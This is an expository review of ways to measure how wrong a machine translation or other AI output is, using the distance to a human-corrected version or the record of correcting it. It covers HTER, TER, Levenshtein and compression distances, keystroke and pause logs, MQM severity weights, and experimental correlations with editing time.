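# Measuring how wrong an output is: distance to the corrected version or the work of correcting it

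## What it means to measure an error by its correction

Correction-based measurement judges how wrong a machine's output was by what a person did to correct it. For example, a translator might edit a machine's draft, a programmer might rewrite a function produced by a coding assistant, or an operator might move a robot arm by hand onto a better path. The output is what the system produced before any correction, and the corrected output is the version the corrector finally accepts.

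A correction leaves two sorts of evidence behind. One is the pair of versions, before and after. An outcome-based measure is a number computed from that pair alone, usually a distance, such as the count of words that differ or the gap in centimetres between two paths. The other is the record of the work. A process-based measure comes from that record: keystrokes, seconds, pauses, the number of times an operator took over. Translation researchers speak of product and process measures and mean the same thing. (In AI training "process-based" names a method that rewards the steps of a model's reasoning; here the process is always the correction.)

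Correcting an output once can provide both outcome-based and process-based measures of its error. In *Exploiting Objective Annotations for Measuring Translation Post-editing Effort*, Specia (2011) had one translator correct 2,525 machine-translated sentences from French into English and another correct 1,000 from English into Spanish. This is called post-editing, which means correcting a machine's text until it meets a stated standard, in this case readiness for publication. For every sentence, Specia recorded the edit distance between the draft and the final version, the seconds spent per word, and the translator's own rating of the draft, from 1 (translate it again from scratch) to 4 (fit for purpose). The distance is outcome-based, the time is process-based, and the rating is an opinion. The time depends on the translator as well as on the error. The French-English translator spent between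 0 and 10 seconds per word and the English-Spanish translator between 0 and 54, although they worked on similar news texts. The second translator had more professional experience and looked more things up.

### Why people go through corrections at all

The alternative, comparing the output with a model answer prepared in advance, is difficult because there are so many right answers. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count them in *HyTER*. Their annotators built networks of interchangeable English phrases for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which were about 24 words long on average. After the researchers merged all the annotators' work, the median Arabic sentence had about 21 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence about 26 billion. Even these networks were incomplete, since translations that other people had made independently differed from the nearest path in the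 network by 19% of their length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

A good output can score badly when it is compared with a single fixed answer. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) give an example in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, a news sentence in which Saudi Arabia denies a report in an American newspaper. The machine translation used "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia", moved "this week" to the front, and left out "American". It is fluent and means nearly what it should, but it needs four edits to match the 13-word reference, an error rate of 31%.

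Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), the most common outcome-based measure in translation, is the distance between an output and a version of it that a fluent speaker has edited until it reads well and has the right meaning. On 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, the average HTER was 33.5 edits per hundred words, compared with 49.6 when each output was measured against the nearest of four reference translations. About a third of the apparent error was therefore a different choice of words.

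A correction made in this way shows what this particular output lacked, which a model answer cannot do, but it is only one of many possible corrections. O'Brien (2004), in *Machine Translatability and Post-Editing Effort*, shows how nine professional translators corrected one machine-translated German sentence from a software manual. The machine had wrongly used "alle" in the phrase meaning "for all IBM documentation". Five translators replaced the word with a form of "gesamt" (entire), three kept it and made the noun plural, and one chose "jegliche" (any). One of the nine also replaced the verb with a synonym, although O'Brien had advised them all not to make purely stylistic changes. The distance between the output and its correction therefore varied from translator to translator, even though the fault was the same.

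### Severity, effort and the amount changed

People interpret a number derived from a correction as a measure of one of three things. The first is the amount changed, or how much text, code or movement differs between the output and its corrected version. The second is correction effort, the work of finding and fixing the error. The third is severity, the harm the uncorrected error would do to anyone relying on the output.

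*Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives two machine-translated sentences that show how far the severity of an error can diverge from the amount of correction it needs. In the first, the machine left out "not" from "Do not buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" A reader who trusts the translation will buy the product, but an editor can fix the error by adding one word. The second, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last," should have said that the battery lasts six hours and recharges fully in thirty minutes. Most readers will work that out, so the harm is slight, but an editor needs at least five word-level changes to turn it into proper English. Measured by the amount changed, the battery sentence is at least five times as bad, even though its error is less severe.

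Outside translation, too, the size of a correction can be a poor guide to the harm an error does. One wrong comparison sign in a program can let strangers into an account, while renaming a variable throughout the program changes hundreds of lines and harms nobody. Severity also depends on the use as much as on the output. A robot arm that travels two centimetres too low does no damage over an empty table but may knock a kettle off a full one. Scarton and colleagues make this point with an older distinction between translation for publication and translation for getting the gist. The battery sentence would need tidying up only for publication.

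Although the amount changed and the effort of typing the change go together in their pair, they are not interchangeable measures, because an editor must find an error before fixing it. "Do buy this product" is faultless English, so an editor who reads only the translation may miss the error. One who checks every line against the original spends time on all the sentences, including the correct ones. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a collection of English-German translations for testing error detectors, uses separate five-point scales for how hard an error is to spot and how much real-world harm it would do if it went unnoticed. The ratings come from a language model, GPT-4o, so they are useful for the distinction but weaker as evidence about people. Errors that are both grave and hard to spot are difficult for any measure that starts from a correction, because the editor may miss them.

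### Krings's three kinds of effort

The usual division of correction effort into three kinds comes from Hans Krings's *Repairing Texts* (2001), a detailed study of people correcting machine translations. Temporal effort is the time an editor needs to bring a sentence up to a given quality. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the type and extent of thinking the repair requires.

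Time and typing are easy to record, but researchers have to infer thinking from other evidence. Krings asked people to say aloud what they were thinking as they worked. O'Brien reports that this slowed them down by almost a third and led them to make more deletions and insertions, so the method changed the process it was meant to study. O'Brien instead used a program that logs every keystroke, pause and dictionary look-up, and treated the pauses as signs of thought. Other researchers also track eye movements. *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (2017) combined keystroke logging with eye-tracking for 13 professional translators and 10 students, counting how often and how long their gaze rested on the text. All of these measures are proxies, since a long pause, for example, may come from a hard problem or from an interruption.

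Thinking and typing together largely determine how long a correction takes, though the time isn't simply their sum, since people think while they type. But a sentence can need a lot of one and little of the other. Inserting the missing "not" takes four keystrokes, counting the space, and possibly a good deal of checking, while the battery sentence needs far more typing and perhaps very little thought.

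Krings's scheme also shows that a distance leaves out some of the editor's work. Researchers often use HTER as a stand-in for technical effort, but *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* points out that an editor may return to the same phrase and change it several times before settling on a solution. A keystroke log records every attempt, including the abandoned ones that the distance between the first and last versions misses.

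But all three kinds of effort are the corrector's. The scheme leaves out harm to the reader, so even with a perfect record of effort, the severity of an error would still have to be inferred.

### Grading severity directly

The alternative to inferring severity is to ask someone to judge it. In translation the leading scheme for doing so is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, which dates from 2014. An annotator highlights the faulty stretch of text, called an error span, gives it a type (an omission, say, which belongs under accuracy), and then chooses a severity level. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out the usual four:

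- Neutral: a matter of preference, or a fault for which the translator is not to blame.
- Minor: an error with limited impact on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose.
- Major: an error that seriously affects those things, for instance through a significant change of meaning, or one in a highly visible place.
- Critical: an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or that poses a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

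Each level has a multiplier. The defaults are 0, 1, 5 and 25, and the penalty for a text is

penalty = Σ (number of errors of type *i* at level *j*) × (multiplier of level *j*) × (weight of type *i*).

The type weights are 1 unless the client wants otherwise; a law firm might give accuracy more weight than style. Dividing the point total by the number of words and multiplying by 1,000 makes texts of different lengths comparable. In one worked example, a text passes if it has at most ten points per thousand words, equivalent to ten minor errors or two major ones. Many organisations fail a text for a single critical error, whatever its total.

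The multipliers are a convention and vary between schemes. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which adapted MQM for research, dropped the critical level because its definition so often depends on the context. It gave minor errors a weight of 1 and major errors 5. The annual Conference on Machine Translation, WMT, uses much the same values. Under the rules of WMT (2025), a critical error counts as a major one, and a minor punctuation error has a weight of only 0.1. Those rules applied to two language pairs. For the rest, annotators used error span annotation, in which they marked spans and then scored the passage from 0 to 100 themselves. In a WMT (2026) task for automatic error detectors, the organisers convert marked spans into a score by subtracting 2.5 points from 100 for each minor error and 10 for each major one. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) uses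 multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500.

Scarton's two sentences show how much this matters. Suppose an annotator rates the missing "not" at a scheme's highest severity level and finds five ordinary minor errors in the battery sentence.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Missing "not" | Battery sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM defaults, Lommel and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| WMT, 2025 | 1 | 5 | as major | 5 | 5 |
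| WMT, 2026 | 2.5 | 10 | none | 10 | 12.5 |
| European Parliament | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 250 |

A severity score can fail in the same way as a distance if it lacks a critical level. With that level, the dangerous sentence scores five or six times as bad as the clumsy one, but without it the two tie, or the clumsy one scores worse, as it does when one counts edits.

The severity labels also mix harm with readability. The instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) define a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning, is difficult to read, or makes the text less usable. A strict annotator could therefore label the battery sentence major as well, because it is hard to read, and the comparison would no longer reflect harm. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) instead has annotators grade each error from 1 to 5, with the lowest grade for things that some translators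 would not call mistakes. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) replaces grades with a yes-or-no judgment by a language model on whether the translation contains a critical error, such as a reversed negation, a wrong number or name, or a new risk to health. The missing "not" would count as a critical error because it reverses a negation.

Trained linguists also disagree in single cases about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how severe it is. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of language and hold that better training will not remove it. They estimate that a quality score becomes stable only above about 200 sentences. They maintain MQM and so have an interest in explaining the disagreement away. But whether or not their explanation is right, anyone who tests a correction-based measure against severity one sentence at a time is comparing it with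 unreliable ratings.

Someone with a reason to want a good score may exploit the measure, improving the score without making the output any less wrong. When Snover and colleagues defined the length by which HTER divides the number of edits, they left out the corrected sentences, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise have lowered the rate by writing long ones. Skimming is a cruder form of exploitation. If an editor skims past "Do buy this product", the distance is zero and the editing time is close to zero, but the error still reaches the reader.

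So we need evidence on whether the distance to the corrected version or the record of the correcting more closely tracks the harm an error would do. We also need to know which is harder to exploit, whether by the system, the corrector or the organisation that publishes the figures.

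## What the formulas count and what they leave out

Most outcome-based measures of text start from a list of permitted changes. The distance between an output and its corrected version is the smallest number of those changes needed to turn one into the other. Which outputs score well depends largely on which changes are on the list and how much weight each one has.

### Levenshtein distance

The simplest list of edits has three entries: insert a character, delete a character, or replace one character with another. If each edit counts as 1, the smallest total that turns one string into the other is the Levenshtein distance, which many writers call edit distance. In *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching*, Navarro gives the example of "survey" and "surgery". Their distance is 2, because replacing the "v" with a "g" and inserting an "r" turns the first into the second, and no single edit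 would. Navarro traces the measure to 1965 work on error-correcting codes, which were meant to recover messages garbled in transmission.

Trying every possible sequence of changes would take far too long. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, showed how to avoid it by solving small pieces of the problem first. Let A be the output, B the corrected version, and D(i, j) the distance between the first i characters of A and the first j characters of B. Then D(i, j) is the smallest of

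- D(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if character i of A differs from character j of B (keep or replace);
- D(i−1, j) + 1 (delete character i of A);
- D(i, j−1) + 1 (insert character j of B).

A computer fills in a table of these values from the top left, and the bottom right cell holds the answer. For "form", corrected to "from", the table is:

| | (nothing) | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
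| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The distance is 2, although the typist made only one slip, swapping two neighbouring letters. The same method works on sentences if each symbol is a word. A single misplaced phrase can then add two changes for every word in it, a deletion where it stood and an insertion where it belongs.

### TER and the search for moves

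Translation edit rate, or TER, deals with misplaced phrases by adding a fourth operation, the shift, which moves a run of adjacent words to another place in the sentence. Snover and colleagues define the rate as

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / (average number of words in the reference translations).

Each of the four operations counts as one edit. Shifting ten words across the whole sentence therefore counts the same as shifting one word by one place, a choice that Snover and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. If there are several references, the program uses the one with the lowest score. The four edits in their example about Saudi Arabia are one shift ("this week"), two substitutions and one insertion. Without shifts, the same example would need six edits.

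The shift makes the minimum much harder to find. The program that computes TER therefore searches greedily, taking whichever step looks best at the moment:

1. Compute the ordinary word-level edit distance, without shifts.
2. Among the permitted shifts, find the one that lowers this distance the most.
3. Carry it out, count 1 for it, and look again. Stop when no shift lowers the distance any further.
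4. Add the distance that remains.

Snover and colleagues illustrate this with letters standing for words. The output is "a d e b c f" and the reference is "a b c d e f c". The ordinary distance is 4. Shifting "b c" to the left gives "a b c d e f", which lacks only the final "c". The total is then 2, one shift plus one insertion. To save time, the program considers only shifts that put words exactly where the reference has the same words. It also accepts a shift that lowers the remaining distance by 1, which saves nothing overall because the shift itself counts as 1. Snover and colleagues found that such shifts tend to align the sentences more sensibly and often save an edit later.

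Shapira and Storer proved in *Edit Distance with Move Operations* that finding the exact minimum number of edits is NP-complete when moves are allowed, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof turns a packing puzzle into a pair of texts. An item of size 5 becomes a run of five a's, and a bin becomes a gap that must end up holding a fixed number of a's. One move per item is enough to turn the first text into the second only if the items fill the bins exactly. A method that always found the smallest number of moves quickly could therefore solve every such packing puzzle quickly too.

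A greedy search can go wrong at its first step. *The Greedy Algorithm for the Minimum Common String Partition Problem* (Chrobak, Kolman and Sgall, 2004) studies a related task, cutting two strings into the same set of blocks, and an algorithm that always takes the longest shared block first. Swapping the two halves of "cdabcdabceab" gives "abceabcdabcd", so two blocks are enough. But the longest shared block, "abcdabc", spans the point where the halves meet. Once the algorithm has taken it, the remaining letters match only in short pieces, and the total comes to five blocks. In the worst case, for strings of length n, the ratio of the greedy answer to the best one grows at least as fast as n to the power 0.43. Chrobak and colleagues also report a flaw in the analysis that Shapira and Storer used to claim a much better guarantee for a nearly identical algorithm.

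These bounds don't apply to TER, whose search chooses shifts by how many edits they save, not by their length. It would solve this example in one shift. But it also never undoes a shift, so it may miss the best combination. Its count can therefore be higher than the true minimum but never lower, because the search always returns a sequence of edits that turns the output into the corrected version.

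### HTER and the instruction to edit as little as possible

For HTER, the human-targeted version of TER, Snover and colleagues wanted the sentence nearest the system's output among all fluent sentences with the right meaning. No program can list those sentences, so they asked people to find a near one. Four native English speakers did the editing, working from reference translations rather than the Arabic. The researchers coached them to keep the edit rate low, mostly by teaching them which changes TER counts. The editing tool displayed the current number of edits, and during training the annotators compared ways to reduce it.

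This coaching is part of the definition. Without it, Snover and colleagues argue, an annotator has no reason to look for a near version and will do whatever is easiest, such as pasting in one of the references. The score is then much higher and no longer reflects the fewest edits that would repair the output. But annotators who are pressed to edit little may leave errors in. A second group therefore checked the corrected sentences for fluency and meaning without seeing the machine's output. They changed 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small oversights such as verb agreement, and the average HTER rose.

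The result also depends on the annotators' skill. The four annotators averaged 29.9, 31.1, 31.5 and 36.4 edits per hundred words, though they did not all correct the same sentences. They were recent recruits, under pressure to spend no more than five minutes on a sentence. They brought the edit rate down by a third compared with TER, while more experienced annotators in an earlier pilot had brought it down by half. HTER therefore partly measures how good the annotator is at finding a small repair.

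Later researchers have often kept HTER's name and formula but applied them to ordinary post-editing. Scarton and colleagues, for example, compute HTER from the versions that five professional translators produced. If a translator wrote a good sentence without trying to stay close to the draft, HTER measures the shortest distance from the draft to that sentence, and another acceptable version may be closer.

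For scoring Scarton's two sentences, a word is any stretch of text between spaces, ignoring punctuation, so "it's" and "Six-hours" each count as one word. The corrected version of the first sentence is "Do not buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" Turning the eight-word output into this nine-word version takes one insertion, so HTER is 1/9, or 0.11.

The second output, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last," has eight words. Its corrected version, "The battery lasts 6 hours and it can be fully recharged in 30 minutes," has fourteen. Only "battery", "30" and "minutes" occur in both, so each of the other eleven words in the correction needs an insertion or a substitution. At least six of these edits must be insertions because the correction is six words longer. Keeping "30 minutes" also takes one shift, from the middle of the output to the end. The minimum is therefore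 twelve edits, and HTER is 12/14, or 0.86.

Small conventions change these figures. Snover and colleagues count punctuation marks as words and divide by the average length of the original references. Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie, in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, divide by the length of the machine's output instead.

| Convention | Missing "not" | Battery sentence |
|---|---|---|
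| Punctuation ignored, divided by corrected length | 1/9 = 0.11 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Punctuation marks as words, divided by corrected length | 1/11 = 0.09 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Punctuation ignored, divided by output length | 1/8 = 0.13 | 12/8 = 1.50 |

The two sentences rank in the same order under every convention, but a reader who compares HTER figures from two studies needs to know how each study split the text and what it divided the number of edits by.

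### Compression distance

Someone who edits a long text may move a paragraph, paste in a passage from another document, or delete a section at a stroke. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a distance that makes such block operations cheap:

d(S→T) = LZ(S|T) − LZ(S).

Here S is the output, T is the corrected version, and S|T is the two joined by a delimiter, a character that occurs in neither. LZ is the number of phrases into which the Lempel-Ziv-77 compression method cuts a text. The method works from left to right, and each phrase is the longest stretch that has occurred earlier in the text, or a single character if that character is new. A repetitive text therefore has few phrases. Subtracting LZ(S) from LZ(S|T) gives the number of phrases needed to describe the corrected version to someone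 who already has the output.

Suppose the output is "abcdef", which has six phrases because each letter is new. If the editor swaps the halves to get "defabc", the joined text adds a delimiter and two copied phrases, "def" and "abc", so the distance is 3. The Levenshtein distance for the same change is 6. If the editor instead inserts three new letters to get "abcxyzdef", the additions are the delimiter, "abc", "x", "y", "z" and "def", so the distance is 6. Rearranging text adds less to the distance than inserting new material, which seems about right for someone working with cut and paste. The distance doesn't start at zero, because the formula as written gives an unchanged text a score of 2, one for the delimiter and one for the copy.

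Devatine and Abraham sometimes join the output to a reference document that the editor may have copied from. A pasted passage then counts as only about one phrase, however long it is. They find that the distance follows editing time more closely than TER does.

The compression distance approximates the smallest number of character edits and block moves, copies and deletions, which is again too hard to compute exactly. Devatine and Abraham cite a 2003 proof that the compression count overestimates this minimum by at most a factor of 4. Gonen, Shapira and colleagues, in *Edit distance with multiple block operations*, give the factor from the same 2003 work as 12. Both factors limit how far the count can be from the minimum, but the minimum itself may not reflect how hard the editor worked.

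### Keystrokes, seconds and pauses

Process-based measures need a log of the editing session. The formulas are mostly simple ratios:

- Keystrokes per character: keys pressed, divided by the number of characters in the output.
- Seconds per word: editing time, divided by the number of words in the output.
- Pause ratio: total time spent in pauses, divided by total editing time.
- Average pause ratio: average length of a pause, divided by average editing time per word.
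- Pause-to-word ratio: number of pauses, divided by the number of words.

Scarton and colleagues use the first two. They divide by length to compare short and long sentences, assuming that editing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of words. Their logging tool records the keyboard but not the mouse, so dragging a phrase to another part of the sentence doesn't add to the keystroke count.

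The three pause measures are meant to capture thinking, and all of them depend on how long a gap between keystrokes must be to count as a pause. Many researchers have used one or two seconds. Lacruz and colleagues argue that short pauses matter too and propose 300 milliseconds. They rule out anything below about 200 milliseconds because routine typing can leave gaps of 150 milliseconds or more between letters. A lower threshold produces more pauses from the same log, so figures from studies with different thresholds are not comparable.

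The three measures are also tied together. Writing out the definitions and cancelling gives

pause ratio = average pause ratio × pause-to-word ratio.

Two editors can therefore have the same pause ratio even if one stops once for ten seconds and the other stops twenty times for half a second each. Lacruz and colleagues report that hard passages tend to produce clusters of short pauses, which raise the pause-to-word ratio and lower the average pause ratio. The pause ratio is the product of these two measures, so the effects tend to cancel. They use this to explain why O'Brien's 2006 study found no link between the pause ratio and the features of a source text that should make its translation hard to edit.

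Some of an editor's work isn't reflected in the distance between the output and the corrected version. In an invented log, the output is "The valve must be closed before the test." The editor wonders about "closed", tries two alternatives, and goes back to the original, so the distance is zero.

| Seconds | What the editor does | Keystrokes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Pauses to read | 0 |
| 6–9 | Deletes "closed", types "shut" | 10 |
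| 9–13 | Pauses | 0 |
| 13–16 | Deletes "shut", types "sealed" | 10 |
| 16–21 | Pauses | 0 |
| 21–24 | Deletes "sealed", types "closed" | 12 |

The output and its corrected version are identical, so the Levenshtein distance and HTER are both zero. The log has 32 keystrokes, or 0.78 per character, and 24 seconds, or 3 per word. The pause ratio is 15/24, or 0.63. The average pause lasts 5 seconds, so the average pause ratio is 5/3, or 1.67, and the pause-to-word ratio is 3/8, or 0.38. The distance would also be zero for an editor who accepted the sentence at a glance. Because the sentence was already correct, the 24 seconds are evidence of the editor's doubt, not of an error.

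### Why the steps can't be fewer than the distance

The invented editor made three word substitutions where none were necessary. The gap between steps and distance can be large, but under stated conditions it can never go the other way. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose an editor turns output A into corrected version B with k operations, all of them from the permitted list and each costing 1. The editor's own sequence is then one of the sequences that lead from A to B. The distance is the smallest cost among all such sequences, and the smallest member of a set can't be larger than any other member. So

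distance(A, B) ≤ k.

The two differ by the editor's unnecessary changes. Wagner and Fischer formalize this with a trace, a set of lines linking each surviving character in A to its place in B. A trace omits the order of the changes and any redundant ones. They prove that every editing sequence has a trace whose cost is no higher than that of the sequence. In the valve sentence, the trace links every character to itself, and its cost is zero.

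A similar bound holds if a company has saved intermediate drafts but no keystrokes. Edit distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. The distances between successive drafts therefore add up to at least the distance between the first and the last, and any excess comes from changes that the editor later undid or changed again.

Published figures often don't meet these conditions. Both counts must use the same operations, which keystrokes and character edits don't. An editor can select a paragraph with the mouse and delete it with one key, while the Levenshtein distance counts every character in it. The distance must also be the exact minimum. TER's greedy search may overestimate it, so an editor could in principle use fewer steps than TER's edit count. Finally, the log must be complete, including mouse actions.

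Even where the bound holds, it covers actions only and sets no minimum for time or thought.

### What a severity weight would add

None of these formulas has a term for harm. We can see this, with length and wording held constant, by comparing Scarton's first output with an invented one that has the same corrected version: "Do not buy this product, it's craziest invention!" The invented output reads badly because it lacks "their", but it would mislead nobody.

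| Measure | "not" missing | "their" missing |
|---|---|---|
| HTER | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Levenshtein distance in characters | 4 | 6 |
| Compression distance | 6 | 7 |
| Keystrokes per character, typing only the missing word and a space | 0.08 | 0.12 |

HTER scores the two errors equally. The finer measures score the harmless omission as worse, because "their" is longer than "not". The compression distance also scores the same mistake differently depending on its direction. If the machine had wrongly added "not", the meaning would be just as thoroughly reversed, but the score would be only 3, because deletions add little to the distance.

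Correction time doesn't account for severity either. The missing "not" takes a few seconds to fix if the editor spots it immediately and longer if the editor has to check the source, but the harm to a reader is the same. Editors may slow down when they notice something dangerous, in which case time would partly reflect severity, but this would need evidence.

The obvious fix is to give operations different weights, which Wagner and Fischer's method allows. They suggest that in spelling correction the weight could depend on the letters, because a typist aiming for "A" is more likely to hit "S" than "Y". An evaluator could likewise give the insertion of "not" a weight of 25, the default multiplier for a critical error in the MQM scheme. The first sentence would then score 25/9, or 2.78, and the battery sentence 0.86, which puts them in the right order.

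But weighting edits by the words involved misjudges some errors. Dropping "or not" from "whether or not it rains" does no harm, while many dangerous errors involve only a wrong digit in a dose or a date. The weights can also be bypassed, because the distance is the smallest total weight of any sequence of edits that produces the corrected version. If inserting "not" has a weight of 25, but inserting "the" and changing one word into another have a weight of 1 each, the smallest total is 2, from inserting "the" and changing it into "not". Whoever sets the weights has to rule out every such workaround.

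Weighting errors by type avoids the detours but does not remove the main difficulty. Lacruz and colleagues describe an earlier score, Mental Load, which ranks types of error by how hard they should be to correct and adds up the ranks. A wrong form of the right word counts 1, an incorrect word 3, a missing word 5, a mistranslated idiom 6, and missing punctuation 8. A sentence with three incorrect words, two mistranslated idioms and one missing punctuation mark scores 3×3 + 2×6 + 1×8 = 29. Lacruz and colleagues point out that an error of rank 9 is unlikely to be nine times as hard to correct as one of rank 1. The ranks also reflect difficulty for the editor, not risk to the reader, so a missing word counts 5 whether it is "not" or "their".

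A weight that reflects severity has to be set for each error in context, by someone who knows what the source says, what the text is for and who will rely on it. Any bilingual reader might be able to do this for a product review, but a drug leaflet would need someone who knows what the dose does. Neither the pair of versions nor the keystroke log contains this knowledge. Even perfect weights would not cover errors that the editor overlooked.

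### Counting the errors left in

Researchers who study typing faced a version of this last problem and found a partial way around it. They typically give people a phrase to copy on a keyboard or phone and compare the result with the original. Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2003), in *Metrics for Text Entry Research*, examined the two measures then in use. The outcome-based measure was the Levenshtein distance between the phrase and the typed copy, divided by the length of the longer one. The process-based measure was the number of keystrokes per character of the finished text.

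In one example, a typist copies a 15-character phrase and hits a stray "x". If the typist deletes it, the distance is zero and the log has 17 keystrokes, or 1.13 per character. If the typist leaves it, the distance rises to 1 in 16, or 6.25%, while keystrokes per character fall to a perfect 1.00. The same slip appears in one measure or the other depending on whether the typist corrects it, so a report that gives only one figure can miss it.

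Soukoreff and MacKenzie's solution was to sort the keystrokes into four classes. C is the number of correct characters in the final text. INF, for "incorrect and not fixed", is the number of errors still in it, including omitted characters. IF, for "incorrect but fixed", is the number of characters that the typist entered and later removed. F is the number of keystrokes spent on removing them, such as presses of the backspace key. Then

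total error rate = (INF + IF) / (C + INF + IF).

The total error rate is the sum of a rate for errors left in, INF / (C + INF + IF), and a rate for errors fixed, IF / (C + INF + IF). In a worked example, the typist omits an "e", types an extra "x" and deletes it, and types an extra "p" that stays. C is 14, INF is 2, IF is 1 and F is 1. The total error rate is 3/17, or 17.6%, of which 11.8 points come from errors left in and 5.9 from errors fixed. Fixing one more error would move it from INF to IF and leave the total unchanged.

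The combined rate, which also counts repaired mistakes, can rank two typists differently from the distance alone. Soukoreff and MacKenzie had twelve volunteers type short phrases with their thumbs on a miniature keyboard. In the condition where the phrase vanished as soon as typing began, one participant left errors in 0.68% of the text and another in 2.53%. But the first had made and repaired far more mistakes, so their total error rates were 16.74% and 3.84% respectively. When the phrase stayed on the screen, so that people could check their work, the average rate of errors left in fell from 2.36% to 0.79%, while the total did not change significantly.

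IF counts every character that was typed and then removed, even a correct one, so someone who backspaces over correct letters to reach an earlier mistake appears to have made extra errors. Soukoreff and MacKenzie acknowledge that the method does not account for the mouse. Zhang and Wobbrock (2019), in *Beyond the Input Stream*, report that the method was still prevalent sixteen years later and criticise its assumption that text arrives strictly one character at a time, which does not suit phones that complete or replace whole words. The method also does not measure how serious an error is, so a wrong digit in a telephone number counts the same as a wrong letter in a greeting.

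The formula suggests that a fuller measure for machine outputs would count both the errors that the corrector fixed and the errors that remain. In a copying test, a program can count the remaining errors by comparing the typed text with the phrase on the screen, which is the only right answer. Post-editing has no single right answer to compare against, so to count the errors a post-editor missed, someone has to check the corrected version again or have inserted the errors beforehand.

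## Experiments that time and log people correcting text

Several research groups have timed people correcting text, logged their keystrokes, and computed the distance between each draft and its corrected version. Distance and the work of correcting agree moderately well. Distance correlates closely with the amount of typing and less closely with the time, which depends a good deal on who does the correcting.

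Researchers usually express this agreement as a correlation. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same sentences. It is 1 if the sentence with the larger distance always took longer to correct, and about 0 if the orderings are unrelated. An ordinary correlation measures how closely the values follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Its square is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half unexplained.

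### How closely distance follows typing and time

Scarton and colleagues had five professional translators each correct the same 1,047 machine-translated sentences, about 27,000 words. The translations came from 41 English-Spanish systems that had taken part in public evaluations between 2008 and 2012. The researchers wanted to know which measure would best rank the sentences by how many seconds per word a translator spent correcting them.

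Besides keystrokes and HTER, they tested two measures that do not need a corrected draft. One was TER against an independent translation. The other was judged adequacy, the average of crowd workers' ratings of how fully a draft expressed the meaning of a reference translation.

| Measure | Rank correlation with time per word, each translator separately | All five averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.76 |
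| HTER | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Judged adequacy | 0.38 to 0.48 | 0.52 |
| TER, independent reference | 0.20 to 0.32 | 0.30 |

HTER and TER use the same formula, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.30 comes from the version they compare the draft with. A correction of that draft is far more informative for estimating an editor's work than a good translation made without it.

Scarton and colleagues also devised a score that is easier to interpret in practice. They sorted the sentences from easiest to hardest by some measure and cut the list in two. They then divided the seconds per word in the easier part by the seconds per word in the harder part, and averaged this ratio over all possible cuts. A random order gives about 1. Sorting by the actual times, the best possible order, gave 0.39. Sorting by keystrokes gave 0.49, by HTER 0.53, by adequacy 0.64 and by independent TER 0.77.

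Keystrokes did best, as expected, since pressing keys takes time. Their lead over HTER was small, and for one translator it almost disappeared (0.68 against 0.67). Scarton and colleagues suspect that this translator used the mouse more, which their tool did not record.

A measure might also be used to estimate something other than correction time, such as harm. Errors like the missing "not" are grave but quick to fix, so they lower the correlation between adequacy ratings and correction time, even though the adequacy ratings are the better guide to harm.

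Devatine and Abraham later reused the same corrections to compare several distances with keystrokes and time. Levenshtein distance had an ordinary correlation of 0.82 to 0.91 with the number of keystrokes, depending on the translator, but only 0.55 to 0.73 with total editing time. The distance is therefore a good substitute for a keystroke count in this kind of work, and it tracks time less closely mostly because editing time doesn't depend only on the amount of typing.

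### Copied passages and long texts

The agreement also depends on how people edit. Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, answer 200 accounting questions in French without any specialist information. Four accounting experts each corrected all 200 answers, which gave 800 timed edits. For each question, the experts could copy from a reliable answer in a company's knowledge base.

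The researchers computed each distance twice, once from the model's draft alone and once from the draft with the reliable answer attached.

| Distance | Correlation with editing time, draft alone | With the reliable answer attached |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Pasting a 300-character paragraph takes a few seconds but adds roughly 300 insertions to the Levenshtein distance from the draft. It adds only about one phrase to the compression distance when the reliable answer is attached. The rise from 0.71 to 0.81 suggests that the experts pasted a lot.

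The Levenshtein figure falls for a different reason. When the reliable answer is attached to the draft, every character the expert did not use counts as a deletion, although nobody deleted it. It is therefore fairer to compare the two distances at their best, 0.81 for compression and 0.68 for Levenshtein. The compression distance still has a clear advantage, but a smaller one than the gap between 0.81 and 0.59.

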